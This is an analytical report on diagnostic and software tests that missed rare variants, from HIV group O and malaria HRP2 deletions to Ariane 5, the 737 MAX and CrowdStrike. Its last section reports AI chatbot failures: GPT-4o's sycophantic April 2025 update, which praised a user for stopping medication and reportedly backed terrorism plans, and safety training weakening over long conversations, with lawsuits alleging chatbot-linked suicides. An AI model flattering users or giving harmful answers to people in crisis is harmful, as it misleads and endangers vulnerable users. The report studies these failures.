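Most HIV tests look for antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes against the virus. A test kit contains pieces of the virus, and antibodies that fit stick to them. In the early 1990s those pieces came from group M, the strains that caused the pandemic. Group O, which circulates mainly in Cameroon and nearby countries, is so different that antibodies against it may stick to those pieces weakly or not at all.

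Researchers described the first HIV-1 group O strain in 1990. *HIV-1/HIV-2 seronegativity in HIV-1 subtype O infected patients* (1994) reported nine infected patients living in France and warned that some standard kits could give a negative result. Schable et al. (1994), in *Sensitivity of United-States HIV Antibody Tests for Detection of HIV-1 Group-O Infections*, tried ten US-licensed tests on blood from eight Cameroonians who probably had group O. Every kit made from synthetic or genetically engineered pieces of the virus missed at least one of the eight infections. Kits made from broken-up whole virus did better, probably because they give antibodies more to bind to.

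The first person known to have group O HIV in the United States was a woman who had moved from Africa to Los Angeles in 1994. She had had swollen lymph nodes for months when her doctors tested her for HIV in February 1995. *Identification of HIV-1 Group O Infection*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the strength of her reaction as a ratio of 0.7, where anything above 1 counts as positive. In October her count of CD4 cells, which HIV destroys, was 132, low enough to meet the American definition of AIDS in anyone with a confirmed infection. One kit was positive on her October blood but negative on a sample taken in November. Tests for the virus's genetic material were also negative, because they too were designed to detect group M sequences.

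CDC officials looking for people like her searched the national AIDS registry and found 91 people who had come from West Africa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Find Rare HIV Strain in L.A. Woman*. In March 1996 they telephoned her doctor, who had never heard of group O. A test designed for group O then confirmed the infection, about 14 months after the first negative result.

She was in the registry only because Los Angeles County had already reported her as an AIDS case, so her doctors had not treated the negative result as conclusive. The delay may still have harmed her by putting off antiviral treatment while her immune system was failing. It's hard to say how much, because the drug combinations that made HIV treatable only came into wide use in 1996. She said she had not given blood in the United States, and researchers who tested stored American blood samples for group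 O found none.

Fewer than 100 people worldwide were known to have HIV group O at the time. The true number was far higher, since an early estimate put group O at 6% of HIV infections in Cameroon. The CDC told reporters that antibody tests missed about one in five group O infections, according to the Roanoke Times' *Rare AIDS Strain Found in U.S* (1996).

Fixing the tests took longer than identifying the problem. *HIV-1 group O virus identified for the first time* (Rayfield, Sullivan and colleagues, 1996) stated that the changes needed to make the tests more sensitive were already known. CDC's report warned that a kit adjusted for group O must not become worse at finding the common strains, which would have missed far more people. The FDA's *Recommendations for Management of Donors at Increased Risk for Human Immunodeficiency Virus* says the agency asked manufacturers to add group O material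 to their kits and try them on group O samples. Meanwhile, blood banks asked donors about their links to the affected countries. In September 2009 the FDA approved the Abbott Prism HIV O Plus test for screening donors (Pharmaceutical Processing World, *FDA Approves Donor Screening Test for Antibodies to HIV*, 2009).

The cheap rapid tests common in Africa also missed group O infections. *Inaccurate Diagnosis of HIV-1 Group M and O Is a Key Challenge* reports that, of seven screening tests tried on ten group O samples in Cameroon, one missed eight samples and another missed two. A more recent review, *HIV-1 Non-Group M Strains and ART*, still advises doctors to doubt a negative rapid test when a patient's symptoms point to HIV.

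### Malaria parasites without the test protein

Many clinics in Africa have no microscope, so health workers diagnose malaria with a strip that reacts to a drop of blood. Most strips for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2, which the parasite can survive without. Alemayehu, Blackburn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detection of high prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2/3 gene deletions* that a related protein, HRP3, can also set off the strip. The parasites hardest to detect are therefore those that have lost the genes for both proteins.

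Eritrea began using rapid malaria tests in 2006, first in health stations and later through community health workers. In 2015, five of its six regions reported patients who tested negative even though a microscope showed the parasite, according to *Rapid diagnostic tests failing to detect Plasmodium falciparum infections in Eritrea* (Berhane, Russom and colleagues, 2017). Investigators looked for faulty strips and staff errors but found neither, which left the parasite itself as the remaining explanation.

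Early in 2016, researchers examined parasites from 50 malaria patients at two hospitals in Eritrea. The parasites lacked the *HRP2* gene in 21 of 26 patients at Ghindae and 10 of 24 at Massawa, according to *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein*. HRP2-based test strips were negative for all 31 of these patients. They had about as many parasites in their blood as the other patients, so light infections don't explain the negative results. Eritrea then switched to tests that don't depend on HRP2.

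The main alternative tests detect a different parasite protein, lactate dehydrogenase, and have generally been worse at finding light infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore advises a country to switch when missing genes cause false negatives in more than 5% of patients with symptoms of falciparum malaria. At around that level, the deletion may cause more missed cases than a less sensitive test would. This cut-off is better founded than the one for the cystic fibrosis panel, because it compares one test's misses with another's. But in a country that tests a million falciparum patients a year, a rate just below the threshold would still mean almost 50,000 false negatives.

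A survey in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows why the definition matters. Among infected children without symptoms, 6.4% had parasites lacking the gene. That is above 5%, but it is weak evidence of how common these parasites are in patients with symptoms. According to *Analysis of false-negative rapid diagnostic tests for symptomatic malaria*, the researchers had to run a second study in health facilities to inform national policy.

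Eritrea's neighbour Ethiopia has the same problem on a larger scale. Health workers there recorded more than 7.3 million malaria cases and 1,157 deaths in 2024, according to *High Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum HRP2/3 Gene Deletions in Ethiopia*, a review from October 2025. *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia* reports that 47 of 249 samples (18.8%) were negative on the strip but positive under the microscope and on a DNA test. Strips can miss parasites for other reasons, so some of the 47 may not have had the deletion.

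Untreated falciparum malaria can kill within days, so some patients with false negatives have very probably died. But the Eritrean reports came from places where microscopes were also used, and those patients were eventually diagnosed. The people at greatest risk saw a village health worker who had only a test strip, so they could not be counted in the hospital survey.

### When the test favours what it misses

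When a diagnostic test misses a variant of a germ, the variant can become more common as a result. Patients with a false negative go untreated and can keep infecting others, while patients with the ordinary strain get treated and stop spreading it. The day-table error in the leap-day pump doesn't spread this way when the maker's tests miss it.

A small advantage of this kind compounds quickly. Suppose each detected infection leads to one new infection on average, and each missed one leads to 1.5. A strain that the test misses will then grow from 1% of cases to about 37% after ten rounds of transmission, even if it is no better than other strains at infecting people.

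Swedish counties used different tests, so this explanation can be checked by comparing them. In late 2006 and early 2007, Herrmann and colleagues found the new strain in 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in counties that had used the Roche or Abbott test, compared with 7% to 19% in counties that used the Becton Dickinson test. They could not yet rule out that the strain was also better at spreading. Later laboratory work found it no fitter than ordinary chlamydia, according to *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011). That review attributes the rapid spread to failed diagnosis and to the strain reaching a group of people who changed partners often.

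The evidence from Eritrea is weaker. The parasites without *HRP2* were genetically less varied than the others and formed two clusters, which is consistent with descent from a few ancestors whose offspring spread quickly. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs* concludes that they probably arose through selection within the country. The low variety could also partly reflect a shrinking parasite population, since Eritrea had cut malaria sharply over the previous decade. There are also no regions that used a different test to serve as a comparison.

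This kind of selection undermines any estimate of rarity made before release. If Roche had checked its test against the 68 infected patients from Örebro in 2002, it would have found no failures and could have concluded, by the rule of three, that the strain made up less than about 4% of cases. That was probably true then, but four years later the strain accounted for 38% of cases.

### DPYD and chemotherapy

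The last case involves variants of the human gene *DPYD*, which encodes an enzyme called DPD. The body uses this enzyme to clear most of a dose of fluoropyrimidines, drugs such as fluorouracil and capecitabine that many cancer patients take. In a patient with a weak version of the enzyme, a normal dose acts like an overdose and can cause severe diarrhoea, a steep drop in blood cell counts and sometimes death. Doctors can prevent much of this harm by lowering the dose or choosing another drug. About 3–5% of white patients have a partial deficiency and 0.02% have a complete one, according to *DPYD Genotyping of Patients with Fluoropyrimidine Treatment*.

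Standard panels test for four *DPYD* variants. Carriers of these are 1.6 to 4.4 times as likely as other patients to have a severe reaction, according to *Testing for Dihydropyrimidine Dehydrogenase Deficiency to Individualize 5-Fluorouracil Therapy*. The evidence for this comes mostly from Europeans, and the four variants are much less common in other populations. British Columbia's public cancer service tests for two more, one found mainly in people of African ancestry and the other in South Asians. The table below combines the frequencies that *Implementation of pharmacogenetic testing in oncology* lists for all six variants.

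| Ancestry | People with any of the four standard variants | People with any of the six | Share of the six-variant total that the four cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 7.3% | 7.3% | 100% |
| Latino | 1.8% | 2.0% | 90% |
| South Asian | 5.1% | 6.3% | 81% |
| Afro-Caribbean | 1.8% | 4.2% | 43% |
| Sub-Saharan African | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| East Asian | 0% | 0% | – |

A sub-Saharan African patient is therefore about 70% as likely as a European to carry one of the six variants, but the four-variant panel would find essentially none of these carriers. The zeros for East Asians mean only that none of the six is common in that group, and some East Asian patients may still have a weak enzyme because of a variant on neither list.

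*The Frequency of DPYD c.557A>G in the Dominican Population* found the same gap in the usual panel, which leaves out the c.557A>G variant. All the patients the study identified as having reduced enzyme activity, 5.1% of the total, had this variant.

The test is meant to predict severe reactions, not only to find carriers, and its sensitivity for that is low even in Europe. *Balance of care activity after EMA recommendation for DPYD gene testing* reports that laboratories in Galicia, in north-west Spain, tested 14 patients after they had reacted badly, and 11 had none of the variants on the panel. That is a sensitivity of 21%, though with so few patients the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 51%. Adding rare variants to the panel would help some of the patients it misses, but not all. *Discovering novel germline genetic variants linked to severe fluoropyrimidine-related toxicity* reports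 that, in a group that was 95% white, much of the toxicity stayed unexplained even after researchers had read all the protein-coding parts of the gene.

The European Medicines Agency has recommended since 2020 that doctors check patients for DPD deficiency before treatment. They can use a gene panel or measure uracil, which the enzyme normally breaks down. A high uracil level in the blood suggests a weak enzyme whichever variant is responsible, so this measurement can detect deficiencies caused by variants missing from the panel, although it has errors of its own. The FDA followed in 2025, when it changed the US labels to tell doctors to test for *DPYD* variants before treatment unless the patient can't wait.

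Requiring a test doesn't protect all patients if its panel is too narrow. *DPYD genetic polymorphisms in non-European patients with severe fluoropyrimidine-related toxicity* warns that patients whose variants are not on the British and European panels will count as normal and receive the full dose, which can kill them. It also describes a vicious circle in which countries with mostly non-European populations don't introduce the test because they lack evidence that it works for their patients, and without testing they gather little evidence.

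Patients with unlisted variants have had severe reactions, and the same review set out to collect reports of them. To blame the panel for a reaction, an investigator would have to show that the patient had tested negative beforehand, that the unlisted variant had weakened the enzyme, and that a lower dose would have prevented the reaction. The Galician cases don't meet the first condition, because nobody tested the patients until after they fell ill.

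### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The table applies the four questions for judging a case.

| Case | Was the failure known? | Did the test leave the variant out? | Was it rare at the time? | Did the omission cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia | In general, but not this strain | Yes, in two of three common tests | Yes | Thousands of missed infections; injuries likely but uncounted |
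| HIV-1 group O | Yes, from 1994 | Partly, since some kits caught some cases | In the US, but not in Cameroon | One documented long delay; its effect on her health is uncertain |
| Malaria | Not when Eritrea began testing, but from 2010 | Yes, in HRP2-based strips | Probably in 2006, but not by 2016 | Many false negatives; deaths likely but untraced |
| *DPYD* | Yes | Yes, in four-variant panels | In Europeans, but not in some African populations | Severe reactions reported; the panel's part in them is seldom clear |

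The first column depends on how broadly one describes the failure. In the 1990s, researchers had reported a few chlamydia strains with no plasmid, so Roche and Abbott could have known that a test aimed only at the plasmid might miss an infection, but they had no reason to expect this particular deletion. In 2010, researchers in Peru reported malaria parasites without *HRP2*. Eritrea could not have considered that when it chose its tests in 2006, but it could have started checking for such parasites five years before the complaints came in.

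The answers in the third column depend on the place. Group O was rare in Los Angeles but a routine problem in Cameroon, and c.557A>G is almost absent in Europeans but common enough in parts of Africa to matter in every large hospital there. A maker that sells one kit everywhere needs a separate answer for each population.

Nobody has a reliable count of injuries for any of the four cases, partly because a missed patient's records show only a negative result, which looks the same as a correct negative. To count the injuries, researchers would have to retest stored samples, contact the people whose results were wrong, and compare their later health with that of similar patients who were correctly diagnosed. Jurstrand and colleagues did the first step for one Swedish clinic.

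The gaps were discovered only because doctors could check the tests against something else. In Halland it was a second chlamydia test, in Los Angeles a patient whose symptoms didn't fit her results, and in Eritrea a microscope. Swedish counties that used a different company's test also reported steady figures, which showed that the fall elsewhere was false. If every county had bought from Roche or Abbott, reported chlamydia cases would have fallen nationwide.

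## Where have untested variants caused software and control systems to fail?

Software failures are usually easier to reconstruct than missed diagnoses, because investigators can often run the same program on the same inputs to find out whether a missing test would have caught the fault. They could do this after the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, and after a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are harder to judge, because the missing test's result would have depended on how pilots behaved.

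### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance units almost unchanged from Ariane 4 to measure its orientation and movement. It carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other broke.

While the rocket stands on the pad, a routine in the unit's software works out which way the unit is facing. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let engineers restart it without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) suggests that engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

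The routine calculates a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and converts it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers knew such conversions could overflow, and their analysis found seven variables at risk. They protected four. To keep the processor's workload below 80%, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

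Ariane 4's flight path kept the horizontal bias value safely below the limit while the routine ran. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the value overflowed in the backup unit. The routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later. The backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

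The supplier could have exposed the fault by feeding the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but didn't because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

Engineers did simulate the whole flight many times at another facility, but with a software model in place of the guidance units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. They considered the units already proven by their own tests, and the facility couldn't produce test signals precise enough to check the navigation. They also needed a model to simulate breakdowns, and the real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulation used steps of 6. As a result, no test ran the real unit on the flight's trajectory.

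The overflow would probably have happened on every normal Ariane 5 flight, although it could not happen on a normal Ariane 4 flight. One realistic simulation would therefore have been enough to find it. Investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual flight path.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a false sensor reading had activated a flight-control function called MCAS.

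The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

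Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing assessed this by having pilots fly a simulator in which the tail moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see a wheel in the cockpit turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the control column become harder to hold.

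The company wanted to see how pilots responded whatever the cause, so it did not simulate any particular cause. Pilots in the simulator tests therefore did not experience the other alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. The control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the cockpit displays show messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

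Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the tail's electric motor. Because of this rating, Boeing only had to show that the systems behind MCAS met the safety requirements for a major hazard.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's control column began to shake during take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew brought it back up. MCAS paused while the flaps were out, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the motor that adjusts the tail and adjusted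 it by hand for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched off the motor soon after the second activation. By then the tail was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest the motor was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. It based its findings on preliminary accident reports, but the gap in the simulator tests doesn't depend on the details of either crash. Adding the alerts to the tests would not have been enough to close that gap, because the Ethiopian crew would probably have passed a test that only required pilots to switch off the motor.

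### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single bad memory read can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, CrowdStrike sends customers small files of detection rules so the software can recognise new attacks.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its software that could apply rules to named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of these rules listed 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Any rule that checked the 21st field would therefore make the program read past the end of its list, which is one of the most familiar faults in programming.

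The tests missed the mismatch because their rules had a wildcard, an entry that matches any value, in the 21st field. The program doesn't need to read a field's value when the rule has a wildcard there. Engineers had chosen 12 fixed test cases to represent normal use, and every rule in them had this wildcard. A separate stress test used a rule that matched everything, which was suited to checking whether the software slowed a computer down but couldn't show whether the 21st value existed. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.

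On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which checked the 21st field for a specific value. A checking program had approved both, but it compared them with a definition that wrongly specified 21 values. CrowdStrike had tested an early rule of this type in the actual software but did not require the same test for each new rule. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the software tried to read the missing 21st value and the computer crashed. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

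The earlier rules had worked for months on a huge number of computers, but none of those rules used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

Testing every combination of wildcards and specific values in 21 fields would take about two million tests, but 21 tests, one for each field, would have been enough here. CrowdStrike now tests each field in every type of rule and releases new rules in stages.

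### A sample of 198 failures

These cases are well known because they did so much damage, so they can't show how often a simple test would have prevented a severe failure. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) instead studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing or processing data across many computers, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. They classified 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

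In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected an error that need not have been serious but handled it wrongly. When a program fails to write to a disk, for example, it usually receives an error signal, and separate code called an error handler determines what happens next. The researchers sorted the catastrophic failures by what was wrong with the error handler.

| Problem | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
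|---|---|
| The handler did nothing, or only recorded the error in a log | 25% |
| The handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The handler was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler was so wrong that running it once would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| The handler failed only in complex situations that the developers had not foreseen | 34% |
| The failure had another cause | 8% |

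The first four rows add up to 58%. Yuan and colleagues say simple testing of the error handlers could have exposed these failures. With only 48 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%. The mistakes in the first three rows are visible in the code, so a developer could find them without running the program.

One of the unfinished handlers was in MapReduce, a system that divides large calculations among many computers. The handler was meant to deal with a rare restart of the program that manages the cluster. When the restart happened, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user had to log in to each machine to stop the jobs.

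Error handlers are a likely place to find rare but severe variants. They run only after something else has gone wrong, so ordinary use seldom tests them. Developers can use code coverage to find handlers that no test has run.

The sample contains only failures, not the errors that the software handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't mean that error handlers usually fail. But mishandled errors caused only 25% of the less severe failures, which suggests that good error handling often keeps a small problem from becoming a catastrophe.

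### Other studies of escaped faults

A study of IBM's MVS operating system found a similar but weaker pattern in failures from 1986 to 1989. Yuan and colleagues report that faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. The 92% figure may therefore be specific to systems built to survive the loss of individual computers, where a fault can become catastrophic only if the recovery also fails.

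A later study, *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017), seems to contradict the claim that simple tests would catch most severe failures. The researchers examined 119 reports from users of Eclipse plugins, the office program OpenOffice and the content management system Nuxeo. They judged that 70% of the faults were extremely hard, if not impossible, to find before release. They counted a fault as hard to find if testers could not reproduce its conditions, did not know about them, or would have had to try far too many combinations.

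The results differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of failures. Gazzola and colleagues included failures of every severity in programs that run on users' computers alongside unpredictable plugins and files. Yuan and colleagues' 58% applies only to catastrophic failures in server systems.

The studies also asked different questions. Yuan and colleagues found that developers could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures with a small automated test once someone had worked out what went wrong. The same share needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order, so a tester who tried inputs without knowing the fault might search for a very long time. Their optimism about catastrophic failures depends on working backwards from each error handler rather than trying inputs. The two studies largely agree that faults are hard to find by trying inputs.

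*Failures and Fixes* (2020) analysed 30 software incidents, and its findings are closer to those of Gazzola and colleagues. It reports that engineers struggled to build test suites and environments that could detect the defects behind the incidents, and to predict how a system would behave as it grew.

*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects that seemed to have escaped testing with the same number that developers seemed to have caught before release, all from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. An automatic procedure sorted the defects into the two groups, and a manual check of 400 cases found 12 mistakes. The escaped defects were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. Cotroneo and colleagues also warn of survivorship bias, because developers design testing tools around the kinds of faults that tests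 already catch.

Their finding could help a developer decide where to look first, but it would not have pointed clearly to either the Ariane 5 or the CrowdStrike defect. The rocket's alignment routine was old, but engineers had deliberately left it unchanged. CrowdStrike's rule type was five months old when it failed. They also don't report how much harm the escaped defects did.

### Hindsight

Before July 2024, a test of the 21st field was one of a vast number CrowdStrike could have run. The need for that test is obvious now that the field is known to have crashed the software. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and this makes an omitted test look more careless than it was.

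One way to correct for this is to describe the missing test without using anything learned from the failure, then count how many tests that description would require. The Ariane engineers didn't know which variable would fail, so it isn't fair to expect them to have checked whether the horizontal bias exceeded 32,767. They could, however, have run the real guidance software through the planned flight, which would have taken one simulation. CrowdStrike would have needed 21 tests to give every field a specific value at least once. Both omissions still look like mistakes by this measure, although the Ariane test would have been expensive.

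For Boeing, the equivalent rule would be to simulate each hazard together with every alert that its possible causes would set off. This could take many more tests, and several crews would have to fly each one because people differ. If one crew in ten would lose control, a test with five crews would have only a 41% chance of showing a loss, and Boeing would need 29 crews for a 95% chance. A good test would also record slow or confused responses, which are probably much more common than crashes.

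Documents written before a failure are better evidence of what people could have foreseen, and the NTSB cites several in Boeing's case. An FAA team wrote in 1996 that secondary alerts on some aircraft made it hard for pilots to identify the main failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found that existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. So the danger of multiple alerts was well known by the time Boeing assessed MCAS, even if this combination was not.

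The Ariane project's own records are similarly damaging, because they show that its engineers recognised the importance of including the guidance units before deciding to leave them out. The Inquiry Board was still fairly sympathetic. It thought the decision risky but called the reasons for it technically valid, and it noted that reviews in a programme of this size deal with thousands of potential failures and that design errors like this one are hard to detect. CrowdStrike's analysis mentions no comparable warning from before July 2024.

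Hindsight affects the study of 198 failures too, because the researchers already knew where each fault was when they judged how easily a test could have found it. They partly addressed this by looking for faults that had not yet caused a known failure. They wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches error handlers for the three obvious mistakes, and ran it on nine widely used systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and raised 115 false alarms.

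The researchers reported 171 of the problems to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. When the study appeared, 70 of the confirmed problems were still unfixed. Some developers saw little urgency because the problems had not caused a known outage, and one wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". HBase's developers fixed an error handler that they had left empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen if a number overflowed, and ignoring it could have lost data.

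## Where have AI systems caused harm that their tests had left out?

The public evidence about harm from chatbots comes mostly from chat logs, company statements and lawsuits. Investigators could rerun Ariane 5's guidance software on the data from its failed first flight, but few outsiders can do the same with a chatbot, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. More is known about driverless cars, because government investigators can demand their records.

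### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and praised them far too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In another reported case it supported plans for terrorism.

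OpenAI had put the update through its usual review, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

| Review step | What it checks | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
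| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |

The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. At this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

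The A/B tests shared a bias with the training because they partly measured thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win such ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. If it won them by flattery, the flattery would appear in the results as an improvement.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite their vague unease because the numbers were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, there was clearly a problem with the model's behavior. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

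The first two of the four questions for judging a case have unusually clear answers here. Sycophancy was a known failure, since Anthropic had published research on it in 2023 and OpenAI's rules for its models included avoiding it. OpenAI says outright that it had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Sycophancy was a common failure that OpenAI left untested. Even if only 1 answer in 100 had been noticeably sycophantic, a test of 300 answers would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Praising someone for stopping their medication is a more severe form, and a rarer one because few users bring up stopping medication, but a test for the common form would probably have given enough warning of both.

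It is harder to say what harm came from leaving out the test. Georgetown Law gives alarming examples, but it doesn't trace a particular injury to the few days the update was in use. Even a failed test might not have stopped the release, because at the time OpenAI used its evaluations of problems such as deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It has since promised to hold back releases over problems of this kind, even when it can't measure them precisely.

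### Long conversations

Chatbots giving dangerous answers to suicidal users is a familiar failure, and OpenAI had tested for it for years. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged a less familiar form. It said that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

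Long conversations are more dangerous partly because they contain more answers. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 answers has a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance. A developer could calculate this from single-message tests. OpenAI described a worse problem, where the chance for each answer rises as the conversation continues, and only tests with long conversations can reveal that.

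According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. By October it had created a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. It had also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. These additions suggest that the earlier tests had gaps, but OpenAI has not said exactly what those tests included.

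In the same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users showed signs of distress.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit signs) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

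OpenAI had said that spring that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week, so a test suite that sampled ordinary conversations would include very few with people in crisis, even though a great many of them were using ChatGPT.

OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that they may change materially. Some users appear in more than one row. Rare signs, like rare diseases, are hard to count because even a low rate of false positives can inflate the total. If a detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, those errors would make up two-thirds of an uncorrected 0.15% estimate.

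The estimates also count people in distress rather than harmful answers. OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its standards had become about 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but didn't report how common they had been before. It also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, and an automated grader judged that the October model behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI had picked these conversations because models tend to fail them, so nobody can calculate the failure rate in ordinary use from the remaining 9%.

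OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. This is a clear improvement, but what counts as a pass is uncertain. Clinicians who rated models' answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance in general agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### What the lawsuits allege

Many families say that ChatGPT's answers contributed to a death. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12. It reports that one side's motion described eight cases, and that five of those were wrongful-death claims for people who died aged 16 to 48.

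Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news report, reported 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

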